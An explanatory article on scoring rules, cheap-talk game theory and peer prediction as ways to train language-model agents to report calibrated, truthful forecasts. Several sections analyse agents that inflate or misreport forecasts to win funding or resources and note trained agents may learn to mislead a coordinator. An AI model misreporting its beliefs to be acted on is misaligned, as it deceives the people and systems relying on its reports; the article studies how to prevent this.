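# Collective forecast calibration as a training signal: scoring rules, peer prediction and cheap talk

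## Forecasts as messages: the setting, the terms and a running example

A probability forecast gives the probability that an event will happen, and forecast calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. Researchers now use calibration as a training signal for language models by rewarding a model when the probabilities it writes fit the outcomes.

Many forecasters benefit when a listener acts on what they say. A sales site gains when the customer buys, and a software agent may gain when a coordinating program picks its plan over another's. Their forecasts are messages as well as estimates, and the honest message may not be the one that benefits them most. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies this problem in groups of language-model agents and proposes a scoring scheme to elicit truthful reports. A designer who wants to penalize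 agents for misreporting, or evaluate someone else's penalty, first needs a few terms from game theory and statistics.

### Senders, receivers and equilibrium

The sender has private information, which economists call its type, and sends a message about it. The receiver reads the message and then acts. In forecasting, the type is a belief q, the probability that the sender privately assigns to an event. The report m is the probability that the sender states to others. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Only the sender sees q, and m does not have to equal q.

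A payoff is a number that measures how well a party does. A strategy is a rule for choosing which report to make for each belief, if the party is the sender, or which action to take after each report, if it is the receiver. A strategy is a best response if no other strategy would give that party a higher expected payoff, given what the other party does. In an equilibrium, each party's strategy is a best response to the other's, and the receiver draws the right inferences from the reports that the sender's strategy produces.

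Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, illustrate this with a job applicant, Sally, and an employer, Rayco. Rayco has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and thinks Sally is equally likely to have high or low ability. Suppose first that Sally's tastes fit her ability. If her ability is high, she gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the undemanding one. If it is low, she gets 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the undemanding one. She has no reason to lie, so there is an equilibrium in which she tells the truth and Rayco believes her.

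Farrell and Rabin then change one payoff, so that a low-ability Sally also gets 2 from the demanding job, perhaps because it pays better. Sally would now claim high ability whether or not she had it, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim. It still considers high and low ability equally likely, and gives her the undemanding job, which is its safer choice. A high-ability Sally is also worse off, because she gets 0 instead of the 2 she would have got if Rayco could believe her.

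In a babbling equilibrium, the sender's messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. A sender who is being ignored has no reason to make the messages informative, and the receiver has no reason to pay attention to uninformative ones. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory that every cheap-talk game has such an equilibrium, so an employer could ignore even the Sally with nothing to hide.

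### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if, of all the events it gives probability m, a fraction m happen. In the running example, three people forecast the same twenty events.

| Forecaster | Report (m) | Events with that report | Events that happen | Share that happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.7 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 |
| Ana | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Ben | 0.45 | 20 | 9 | 0.45 |
| Cleo | 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 |
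| Cleo | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 0.20 |

Ana gave ten events a probability of 0.7 and seven came true, so she is calibrated at 0.7. She is also calibrated at 0.2. Ben is calibrated too, but only because he gave every event the same probability, which happened to match the overall rate. Because his forecasts are constant, they have no resolution, which is how far forecasts separate the events that happen from those that do not. Cleo separates the events exactly as well as Ana does but overstates the probability of the likelier ones. A receiver who knows her record can read her 0.9 as 0.7, but no such correction would make Ben's forecasts useful.

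A strict test on a record as short as ten forecasts would fail many honest forecasters. If ten independent events each have a probability of 0.7, exactly seven of them happen only about 27 percent of the time. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) likewise notes that a truthful sender may fail its own test if the margin of error is small enough.

The property site Redfin labels a house a "hot home" if it estimates at least a 70 percent chance that the house will have an accepted offer within two weeks of being listed. In *Costly miscalibration*, Guo and Shmaya (2021) followed 2,150 houses that carried this label in Cook County, Illinois, in March 2018. Only 53.1 percent had an accepted offer in time. If the label were accurate, a share that low would occur by chance in fewer than one in ten thousand samples of this size. The algorithm may have overstated the odds because that suits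 a sales site, or because its estimates were poor. The gap does not show which, and a penalty on miscalibration would apply equally in both cases.

Calibration helps the receiver, who can take a forecast of 0.7 at face value without knowing how the forecaster arrived at it. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) describes calibration as a weak form of commitment. In much of the theory of persuasion, the sender announces and commits to a complete rule for what it will say, and the receiver has to understand and trust that rule. A sender who only has to keep its forecasts within a given calibration error commits to much less, so the receiver doesn't have as much to check.

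### What a training signal does

A training signal is a number that changes which behaviour a learning system repeats. In reinforcement learning, the system tries responses, a formula gives each response a reward, and an update makes the better-rewarded responses more likely.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right six times in ten gets the same reward whether it states a confidence of 0.6 or 0.99, so the reward does not discourage overconfidence. Xu et al. (2026) note this problem with rewarding correctness alone in their survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*. The training method in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) addresses it by adding a second term that lowers the reward when the model is confident and wrong, or doubtful and right.

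Game theory describes what an agent would do once it had found its best response, but a training run may stop well short of that. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) varied only the scoring formula, keeping the model, data and number of training steps fixed. All five formulas make truthful reporting the best policy in expectation, but the resulting forecasters differed in their calibration and in how well they distinguished likely events from unlikely ones. Researchers can therefore use incentives to work out where training should lead, but they still need to check the trained model's forecasts.

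### Cheap talk, costly signals and the cost of misreporting

Cheap talk is communication that does not directly affect the sender's payoff, cannot be checked and binds no one. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) describes it as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". A costly signal is a message whose cost to the sender depends on the sender's private information, so the receiver can infer something from the sender's choice to send it. A misreporting cost, which economists also call a lying cost, arises only when the message departs from the truth.

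The classic example of a costly signal is education in Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and an employer who cannot tell them apart sets wages by education. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so they don't get the education. The more productive workers spend only 0.75 for the same gain, so they do. The employer can then tell the two groups apart by their education, even though education in this example doesn't make anyone more productive. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer could not distinguish them.

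A misreporting cost falls only on people who misreport, whereas in Spence's model even able workers bear a cost to signal. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, attributes this cost to audits that lead to penalties, the effort of falsifying figures, and dislike of lying. His model multiplies the cost by a factor k, so messages are cheap talk at k = 0. At any k above 0 they are costly signals, because the same inflated claim is more costly to a sender for whom it is further from the truth. Even then, in the equilibria Kartik studies, nearly every sender overclaims, and the receiver expects this and discounts their claims.

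The label matters because calling an agent's report a costly signal implies that the receiver has a reason to believe it, or at least to learn something from it. Adding a penalty to the agent's reward does not by itself supply that reason, because the penalty may be too small to change any report, or it may reduce the rewards of honest and dishonest agents equally.

### The running example

An agent knows something about a project, and a coordinator decides whether to fund it. The agent believes the project will succeed with probability q, which is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 across projects. The agent's beliefs are calibrated, so, for example, 70% of the projects with q = 0.7 succeed. The agent sends a report m, and the coordinator sees only m before deciding.

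The coordinator wants to fund the project only if q is at least 0.6. For example, a gain of 0.4 from a success and a loss of 0.6 from a failure would produce this cut-off, because funding would then be worth 0.4q − 0.6(1 − q) = q − 0.6 on average. The agent gains B = 0.04 if the coordinator funds the project, whether the project succeeds or fails. The table shows how this gain from being believed conflicts with the coordinator's interest when the coordinator takes reports at face value.

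| Belief (q) | Coordinator's expected gain from funding | Agent's gain if it reports q | Agent's gain if it reports 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.30 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.55 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.80 | +0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

With no information about individual projects, the coordinator can use only the average of q, which is 0.5. That is below the cut-off, so the coordinator funds nothing and gains nothing. Funding everything would lose it 0.1 per project. If it could see q, it would fund the 40 percent of projects at or above 0.6 and gain an average of 0.08 per project, including unfunded ones. Honest reports are therefore worth up to 0.08 per project to the coordinator, but an agent with a weak project can gain 0.04 by misreporting, which makes the reports less useful.

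The agent is in the same position as Sally when she wants the better-paid job regardless of her ability. Without a penalty for misreporting, its reports will be no more credible than hers. The sales platform in Guo and Shmaya's model has the same motive, since it receives 1 if the customer buys and 0 otherwise, however good the product is.

With a charge, the agent's reward for one project becomes

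reward = B × (1 if the coordinator funds, 0 if not) − η × penalty

where η, the penalty weight, is the factor that multiplies the score in the agent's reward. Ideally the penalty would be the gap between m and q, but only the agent has q. Any penalty that a designer can compute has to use something observable in its place.

### What the designer has to choose

1. Whether outcomes become known. In the plain version of the example the coordinator eventually learns y for every project, even for those it turns down (another funder may take them on). In practice a rejected project often leaves no outcome, and some questions never resolve. A designer without outcomes can still score an agent's report by how it relates to other agents' reports, which is peer prediction.

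2. What to penalise. A proper scoring rule compares each report with its own outcome, by a formula whose expected value is best when m equals q. A miscalibration cost is a penalty on the gap between what a report says and how often the event happens when the agent makes that report. The difference shows in an agent that always reports 0.5. Half of all projects succeed, so its miscalibration is zero, while a strictly proper scoring rule gives it a worse expected score than an honest agent.

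3. How heavily to penalise. At η = 0 the reports are cheap talk again. Above zero, the weight means little until one compares it with B, because a gain of 0.04 can outweigh a light penalty. Guo and Shmaya call their version of this weight the cost intensity, and in their model a customer responds less readily to the platform's recommendation when the intensity is low.

4. Whom to charge. A coordinator with several agents may average their reports into one pooled forecast and score only that. Two agents who both believe 0.5 and report 0.9 and 0.1 still produce a pooled 0.5, so a score on the pool costs them no more than honesty would.

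5. When to charge. The designer can apply the penalty after every forecast, or after a batch large enough to estimate frequencies. It can also apply it during training alone, in which case the finished agent pays nothing at the moment it reports. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* has a continuous version: the receiver acts on a forecast only while the sender's past record is close enough to calibrated, and otherwise disregards it until the record recovers. The sender's penalty there is lost influence, and nobody has to set an η.

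## What reports convey when misreporting costs nothing

A penalty on misreporting is worth adding only if the coordinator does badly without one. We can find out how badly by setting η to 0 in the running example, so that the agent cares only about getting its project funded.

If the coordinator believes the reports, every agent with a weak project claims at least 0.6. The average q among projects with such reports is then 0.5, the same as with no reports, so the coordinator stops funding. Raising the funding threshold to 0.9 doesn't help, because every agent then reports 0.9.

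No other code for the reports solves this problem. Every agent, whatever its q, picks a report with the highest available chance of funding, so all the reports in use have the same chance. If that chance were above zero, the average q behind each of those reports would have to be at least 0.6, which is impossible when the average over all projects is 0.5. The coordinator therefore funds nothing in every equilibrium and forgoes the 0.08 per project that honest reports would bring. Agents with strong projects also lose the 0.04 they would have received.

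The size of B makes no difference here, because inflating a report carries no penalty. An agent that stood to gain a hundredth as much would inflate its report just as readily.

The coordinator could tolerate a good deal of exaggeration. If only agents with q of 0.2 or more claimed at least 0.6, their average q would be exactly 0.6, and the coordinator would break even by funding them all. If only agents with q of 0.3 or more made the claim, it would gain 0.035 per project. The reports fail because agents with the worst projects gain as much from the claim as anyone else.

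### When the sender wants only a little more

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the Crawford–Sobel model, in which the sender's wishes do depend on what it knows. The model fits the running example if the coordinator chooses a budget a, anywhere from 0 to 1, instead of deciding yes or no.

The distribution of q is the same as before. The coordinator's ideal budget is q, and its loss from a budget a is (a − q)². The agent prefers a slightly larger budget, q + b, and its loss is (a − q − b)². Both parties know the bias b, which is the distance between their ideal budgets and is unrelated to the payoff B.

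Reporting q exactly is not an equilibrium for any b above zero, because an agent whose reports the coordinator believed would report q + b instead. Vaguer reports can still be an equilibrium. For example, the agent could say only "low" when q is below a cutoff t and "high" when it is above.

1. After "low", the average q is t/2, so the coordinator sets that budget. After "high", it sets (1 + t)/2.
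2. The agent prefers whichever of the two budgets is closer to q + b.
3. An agent exactly at the cut must be indifferent, so t + b lies halfway between the two budgets. Solving for t gives t = 1/2 − 2b, as Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024) show in *Bayesian Bullshit*.

With b = 1/10, the cut is at 0.3 and the budgets are 0.15 and 0.65. An agent with q = 0.25 wants a budget of 0.35. That is 0.20 away from the low budget and 0.30 away from the high one, so the agent truthfully says "low". It would exaggerate slightly if it could, but its only other option is to say "high", which would raise the budget to 0.65.

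The same indifference condition applies at every cut when there are more than two intervals, and it makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest interval has length L, then N intervals fill the range from 0 to 1 when NL + 2N(N − 1)b = 1. Since L has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

At b = 1/10, the left side is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so at most two intervals are possible. At b = 1/20, it is 0.6 for three and 1.2 for four, so the maximum is three. At b = 1/4, it is 1 for two intervals, which leaves only babbling, with a single interval covering everything.

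| Bias (b) | Most intervals | Cuts | Budgets the coordinator sets | Coordinator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 0.067, 0.300, 0.733 | 0.016 |
| 1/10 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.15, 0.65 | 0.031 |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | none | 0.5 | 0.083 |

The highest interval is always the widest, so the reports are vaguest about the best projects. At b = 1/20, for example, the top report covers every q from 0.467 to 1.

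In each of these equilibria, the agent's expected loss exceeds the coordinator's by b², so before the agent learns q, both parties prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. Equilibria with fewer intervals also exist, and the model doesn't guarantee that the parties will reach the best one. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but they supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

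When the coordinator sets a budget, agents with q = 0.25 and q = 0.9 want different budgets, so they may choose different reports even though misreporting carries no penalty. When the coordinator only decides whether to fund, both agents want the same decision, so they have no reason to report differently.

### Cheap does not mean worthless

Cheap talk can convey information. Talk is "cheap" when sending a message does not directly affect the sender's payoff. How much the receiver can learn from it depends on how far the two parties' interests agree.

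The funding version also shows this once the agent has a stake in the result. Suppose the agent still gets 0.04 if a funded project succeeds, but loses something if it fails. Its payoff still doesn't depend directly on its report, so this is still cheap talk.

| Agent's loss if a funded project fails | Agent wants funding if q is at least | Average q of those projects | Coordinator's gain per project |
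|---|---|---|---|
| 0.060 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.080 |
| 0.040 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| 0.017 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.035 |
| 0.010 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 (funds nothing) |

In the top row the agent and the coordinator agree about every project. The agent can report its exact q, the coordinator can believe it, and neither has a reason to do anything else. In the second row they disagree about projects with q between 0.5 and 0.6. The coordinator could no longer believe exact reports, but it could believe a plain request for funding, which brings the coordinator 0.075 of the possible 0.08.

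A babbling equilibrium exists in every row, including the top one. Blume, Lai and Lim's (2017) survey, also titled *Strategic Information Transmission*, illustrates this with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. A sexton hangs lanterns in a church tower to tell Paul Revere whether the British soldiers are staying home, setting out by land or setting out by sea. The two men want exactly the same thing, but it would still be an equilibrium for the sexton to hang lanterns at random and Revere to ignore them.

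Farrell proposed a way of ruling out some of these equilibria, which Blume and colleagues describe. When a sender in an equilibrium makes a new claim, "my type is in this set", the receiver should believe it if the senders who would gain from being believed are exactly the ones in the set. In the top row, suppose the equilibrium is babbling and the coordinator funds nothing. If an agent then claims that its q is at least 0.6, the claim is credible because only agents with such projects would gain from being believed, so the test rules out babbling. In the original example, every agent would gain from being believed, so the same claim isn't credible. The test is limited as a general rule because, in the Crawford–Sobel model, whenever informative equilibria exist, it rejects them along with the babbling one.

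People with shared interests can also stop babbling without a common language. Blume and colleagues report a 1998 experiment in which six senders and six receivers were repeatedly re-matched. Senders could use only the messages A and B, which had no agreed meaning, but everyone could see how senders had used them in earlier rounds. Messages led to the right action 48 percent of the time in the first period, about the rate expected from guessing, and 95 percent of the time by the twentieth.

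### People tell more truth than they should

Conflicting interests are harder to study outside a laboratory, because an observer rarely knows what the sender knew. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) set how far the players' interests conflicted. Their subjects, mostly UCLA undergraduates, played in pairs for money and never had the same partner twice.

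In each round of Cai and Wang's experiment, the sender saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, with equal probability) and sent a message about it, and the receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the number, and the sender earned most if the action exceeded the number by d. Cai and Wang varied d and compared the results with the most informative equilibrium. A correlation of 1 between number and message would mean complete honesty, and 0 would mean babbling, where messages are unrelated to the number.

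| Conflict (d) | Rounds | Correlation of number and message: predicted | Actual | Receiver's average points: predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 110.0 | 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 70 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 95.4 | 93.5 |
| 2 | 390 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 87.4 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 580 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 71.6 | 65.8 |

Messages became less informative as the conflict grew, as Sobel and Crawford's theory implies. But senders revealed more than the equilibrium predicts in every condition except the first, where the theory predicts complete honesty. At d = 4 the only equilibrium is babbling, yet the messages still carried information. The secret number averaged about 6 when the message was 9, as it was in 332 of the 580 rounds, and under 3 when the message was 1.

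The receivers didn't benefit from this, because they trusted the messages too much. At d = 4 they averaged 65.8 points, but would have averaged 71.6 by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. After a message of 5, for instance, the secret number averaged 3.25 and the receivers' action averaged 4.29. The frequencies that Cai and Wang report imply that a receiver who knew what each message usually meant could have averaged about 77. In two further sessions with milder penalties for a bad match, receivers did about as well as they would have by ignoring the messages.

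Cai and Wang attribute much of the excess honesty to limited strategic thinking. Some senders just tell the truth and some receivers just believe them, while others think a step or two ahead. Practice didn't remove the excess honesty, as 32 subjects who played 31 rounds at d = 4 showed no trend towards babbling. *Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) found similar behaviour among Taiwanese subjects. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) reviews 25 years of such experiments. It finds support for the prediction that less information gets through as preferences diverge, but little or none for the precise pattern of messages and actions in the theory.

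A designer shouldn't count on trained agents to show the same excess honesty. Thirty-one rounds is very little practice by reinforcement learning standards, and even people don't always stay honest. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, Minozzi and Woon (2016) had two senders compete to influence one receiver. The senders again revealed more than predicted at first, but they exaggerated more as the experiment went on, and communication broke down.

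### Learning agents and language models

An early experiment with learning agents produced a result closer to babbling. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of neural networks to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had its own hidden values for the items, and if the pair ran out of turns without agreeing, both got nothing. In one condition, the agents could exchange strings of symbols that had no prior meaning and were not binding.

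Agents rewarded only for their own share achieved 0.75 of the best possible joint reward with this channel and 0.77 without communication. Their messages were mostly a single repeated symbol. When Cao and colleagues rewarded both agents for the sum of their shares, the pair achieved 0.99 with the channel and 0.95 without it, so this kind of network could learn to use the symbols. Conflicting interests may not fully explain why the selfish agents failed to communicate, since they had to invent a language as well as find a reason to believe each other's messages. Selfish agents that sent each other binding proposals learned to divide the items fairly.

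Language models start with a shared language, which removes that obstacle. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, tested pairs drawn from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Each agent had private projects that needed particular mixes of resources, such as wood and stone, and both bought from the same limited supply. Each could send up to five messages before they bought simultaneously. If their combined requests for a resource exceeded the supply, both got nothing that round.

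Yao and colleagues compared joint efficiency, the pair's total reward as a share of the best possible total, with and without the messages.

| Conflict between the agents' goals | Joint efficiency without talk | With talk |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 18.0% | 63.2% |
| Moderate | 29.0% | 75.3% |
| None | 56.8% | 87.2% |

The differences are too large to dismiss, even though the baseline without talk has only four games for each combination of model and condition and covers only models paired with copies of themselves.

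Most of the improvement probably comes from avoiding collisions. In the most competitive condition, the agents stayed within the supply in 21.8 percent of rounds without talk and 69.5 percent with it. An agent that plans to buy six units of wood has good reason to announce this truthfully, because it would lose its reward in a collision. Talk helped by about 30 points even when the agents' goals were fully compatible and they had nothing to gain from deceiving each other.

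Joint efficiency is a poor measure of honesty for the same reason. Suppose one agent exaggerates what its project is worth, persuades the other to leave it the wood, and then buys exactly what it said it would. The pair avoids a collision and may score well. Efficiency adds the two agents' rewards together, so it can't show whether one got its share by misleading the other. The running example is even less favourable to cheap talk, because the agent reports a private belief and loses nothing if the coordinator acts on a false report.

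### Testing whether the reports help

A designer can measure the value of unpenalized reports by checking whether the coordinator who receives them does better with them than without them. The coordinator decides on a batch of projects with known outcomes, using the reports, and the designer scores each decision by what the coordinator gains or loses. The same coordinator then decides on the same projects without the reports, but with everything else it normally sees, and the designer compares the average scores.

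In the running example, about 200 projects are enough to detect the full gain of 0.08 from honest reports. The standard error of the average would be roughly 0.02, so that gain would be about four standard errors above zero, while a gain of 0.02 could easily be noise.

Two variations help to explain a poor result. Shuffling the reports among the projects keeps their overall level the same but removes any link with the outcomes, so a coordinator that does equally well with shuffled reports isn't using their content. The designer can also replace each report with the share of past projects that succeeded after a similar report. If the coordinator then does better, the original reports were informative and it was misreading them, as Cai and Wang's receivers did. In that case, the designer can improve how the coordinator interprets reports and may not need to penalize the agents.

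The designer should run the test after the agents have trained with a coordinator that acts on their reports, and repeat it as training continues. Agents that have never gained from being believed may report honestly only because they haven't yet learned to misreport.

A good result shows that the reports are useful but not that they are honest, since Cleo's inflated forecasts were useful too. It also limits how much a penalty can add. When agents lose as much from a funded failure as they gain from a funded success, reports without a penalty can already bring the coordinator 0.075 per project, and even a perfect penalty could add only 0.005.

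## Charging for errors with a proper scoring rule

When the coordinator learns whether each project succeeded, the designer can penalize the agent for the gap between its report and the outcome. A single outcome is weak evidence of the agent's belief, since projects with q = 0.5 and q = 0.9 may both succeed. But the agent must report before it knows the outcome, so it chooses the report with the lowest expected penalty. Under a proper scoring rule, no report has a lower expected penalty than the honest one.

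### The Brier score

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the squared gap between report and outcome, (m − y)². An agent that reports m pays (1 − m)² if the project succeeds and m² if it fails. It believes the project will succeed with probability q, so its expected loss is

q(1 − m)² + (1 − q)m² = m² − 2qm + q = (m − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (m − q)² is the penalty for misreporting. It is zero when the report equals the belief and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The term q(1 − q) reflects the project's own uncertainty. It doesn't depend on the report, so honest agents incur it too.

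Suppose the agent believes the project has a 0.5 chance of success but reports 0.8. Its penalty is 0.04 if the project succeeds and 0.64 if it fails, which averages 0.34. Reporting 0.5 would give a penalty of 0.25 either way. Exaggerating therefore adds 0.09 to the expected penalty, which is the square of the 0.3 gap between the report and the belief. The designer never sees q, but the agent's expected penalty still grows with the report's distance from q.

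A high loss is not evidence of dishonesty. An honest agent with q = 0.5 expects to lose 0.25, while an agent that believes 0.9 and reports 0.7 expects to lose only 0.13. Exaggeration also lowers the loss on some projects. When a project with q = 0.5 succeeds, an agent that reported 0.8 loses 0.04, compared with 0.25 for an honest report. The extra loss from this exaggeration averages 0.09 per project with a standard deviation of 0.30, so it takes about 45 such projects for the average to be two standard errors above zero.

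### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score, or log score, charges −ln m if the project succeeds and −ln(1 − m) if it fails, where ln is the natural logarithm. The penalty depends on how much probability the agent gave to what actually happened. The expected loss is

−q ln m − (1 − q) ln(1 − m).

The slope of the expected log loss with respect to m is (m − q)/(m(1 − m)). It is negative when m is below q and positive when m is above q, so the expected loss is lowest at m = q and the log score is also strictly proper.

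An agent that believes the probability of success is 0.5 but reports 0.8 has a log loss of 0.223 after a success and 1.609 after a failure, for an expected loss of 0.916. An honest report has an expected loss of 0.693, so misreporting adds 0.223. As with the Brier score, the expected loss is the sum of a penalty that depends on the report and an amount that honest agents also incur. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between belief and report, and the remainder is the entropy of the belief.

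### Absolute error rewards extreme reports

A designer might prefer the plain gap |m − y|, which looks simpler than squaring it. Its expected value is

q(1 − m) + (1 − q)m = q + (1 − 2q)m.

This is a straight line in m, so its lowest point is at one end. An agent with q above 0.5 does best to report 1, and an agent with q below 0.5 does best to report 0. If q is 0.5, every report has the same expected penalty. The table gives the expected penalties for an agent that believes 0.7.

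| Report (m) | Brier | Log | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.632 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.639 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.765 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

In the running example, an agent penalized by absolute error would exaggerate even if it had no interest in getting its project funded. It would report 1 for every project above 0.5. A coordinator who believed these reports would fund the loss-making projects between 0.5 and 0.6 and couldn't tell a project at 0.55 from one at 0.95.

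Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, frame the same idea in terms of a reward, which equals the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to what happened. They warn that this linear score is improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

The zero-one score is proper but not strictly proper. It gives a forecast 1 point if the outcome assigned the higher probability happens. An agent that believes an outcome has a probability of 0.7 maximizes its expected score by reporting 0.7, but reporting 0.51 or 0.99 would give it the same expected score.

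### The general form

Every proper scoring rule corresponds to a convex function, one whose graph never bends downwards. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits the general result for events with finitely many outcomes to McCarthy in 1956, and the complete version to the 2007 edition of Gneiting and Raftery's paper. The form for probabilities of distinct outcomes is usually named after Leonard Savage, who published it in 1971.

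The result can be shown on a graph if the penalty is negated to make it a reward. The horizontal axis shows beliefs from 0 to 1, the vertical axis shows expected reward, and the graph contains a curve that sags like a hanging chain. Each report corresponds to the straight line that touches the curve at the reported value. The line's height at the right edge is the reward if the event happens, and its height at the left edge is the reward if it doesn't. Its height at a belief q is therefore the expected reward for an agent with that belief who makes that report.

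A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangent lines except at the point where they touch. An agent with belief q therefore does best by choosing the tangent at q, which means reporting q. If it chooses another tangent, the vertical gap between that line and the curve at q is the expected score it loses by misreporting.

The curve for the Brier score is −q(1 − q). The line for a report of 0.8 runs from −0.64 at a belief of 0 to −0.04 at a belief of 1. At a belief of 0.5, the line is at −0.34 and the curve is at −0.25, so reporting 0.8 lowers the expected score by 0.09, as before. If part of a curve is straight, a single line touches it along that whole stretch, and an agent whose belief falls there has no incentive to report it rather than another belief in the stretch. The rule is then proper but not strictly proper.

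Gneiting and Raftery also present a 1989 result by Schervish that connects these rules to decisions. For example, coordinators might have different funding cut-offs c, with an expected gain of q − c from funding a project. If an agent believes 0.5 but reports 0.8, a coordinator with a cut-off of 0.6 wrongly funds the project and loses 0.1, and one with a cut-off of 0.75 loses 0.25. Coordinators with cut-offs below 0.5 or above 0.8 make the same decision as after an honest report. If the cut-offs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average loss is 0.045, half the expected Brier penalty for reporting 0.8 instead of 0.5.

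Other proper scoring rules weight the cut-offs differently. The log score gives a cut-off c a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at c = 0.5 and about 101 at c = 0.99. A rule is strictly proper if it gives some weight to every interval of cut-offs.

### Choosing between Brier and log

Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, so the choice depends mainly on how much errors near 0 and 1 matter. The next table compares how heavily each rule penalizes three misreports.

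| Belief (q) | Report (m) | Brier price | Log price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.0081 | 0.016 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.0081 | 0.144 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00008 | 0.014 |

The Brier penalty depends only on the size of the gap, so it is the same for the errors in the top two rows. The log penalty is almost nine times as high for the agent that turns 0.9 into 0.99, because that change cuts the stated chance of failure from one in ten to one in a hundred. In the bottom row, the agent understates a rare risk tenfold, yet the Brier penalty is very small. The log score therefore suits agents that warn of rare failures. In the running example, however, the only cut-off is 0.6, so confusing 0.9 with 0.99 changes no decision.

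The log score's sensitivity comes with unlimited penalties. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, but the log penalty for a wrong report of 0.999 is 6.9, and for a wrong report of 1 it is infinite. One such error can outweigh hundreds of good forecasts in an average. A designer can cap the penalty at 4.6 by accepting only reports between 0.01 and 0.99. An agent whose belief lies in that range still gets the best expected score by reporting it.

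Capping the penalty instead of the report would make the rule improper, because an agent could sometimes lower its expected penalty by overstating its confidence. Suppose the log penalty is capped at 3. An agent that believes an event has probability 0.9 has an expected penalty of 0.325 if it reports 0.9. If it reports 1, the penalty is 0 when the event happens and 3 when it doesn't, so the expected penalty is 0.300.

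Neither rule does much to discourage small misreports. Under the Brier score, misreporting a belief by e adds e² to the expected penalty, so a misreport of 0.1 adds 0.01 and one of 0.01 adds 0.0001. Under the log score, a small misreport adds about e²/(2q(1 − q)), which is 2e² at a belief of 0.5 and 5.6e² at 0.9. A larger penalty weight η makes either rule steeper, so a fair comparison should account for the weights. A Brier score with twice the log score's weight is as steep as the log score around 0.5, but less steep near 0 and 1.

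With more than two possible outcomes, the Brier score adds up the squared gaps for all of them, so it also depends on how the agent divided probability among the outcomes that didn't happen. If an agent gave 0.5 to the outcome that occurred, its Brier penalty is 0.5 if it put the other 0.5 on a single alternative and 0.375 if it split the other 0.5 evenly between two. The log penalty is 0.693 in both cases.

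The Brier score is the safer default for a coordinator whose cut-off is well away from 0 and 1, because it needs no limits on reports and no single error can dominate the total.

### What the guarantee assumes

These results assume that the agent cares only about its expected score. The agent in the running example also gains B from funding, so a proper score alone does not make it honest. People can also have motives the designer didn't plan for. Benoit, Dubra and Romagnoli, in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters Controlling for Control*, found that their subjects' reports about themselves were 18 percent above their true beliefs. The subjects preferred bets on their own ability to equally good random bets, and a higher report made them more likely to get a bet on their ability.

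The agent must also be risk neutral, meaning it values a gamble at its average payoff. Suppose a person receives 1 − (m − y)² dollars and values money by its square root, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. With a belief of 0.8, this person does best to report about 0.74, because moving towards 0.5 narrows the gap between the good payment and the bad one. A program that maximizes its average reward gains nothing from this shift, unless the designer transforms the score in a similar way.

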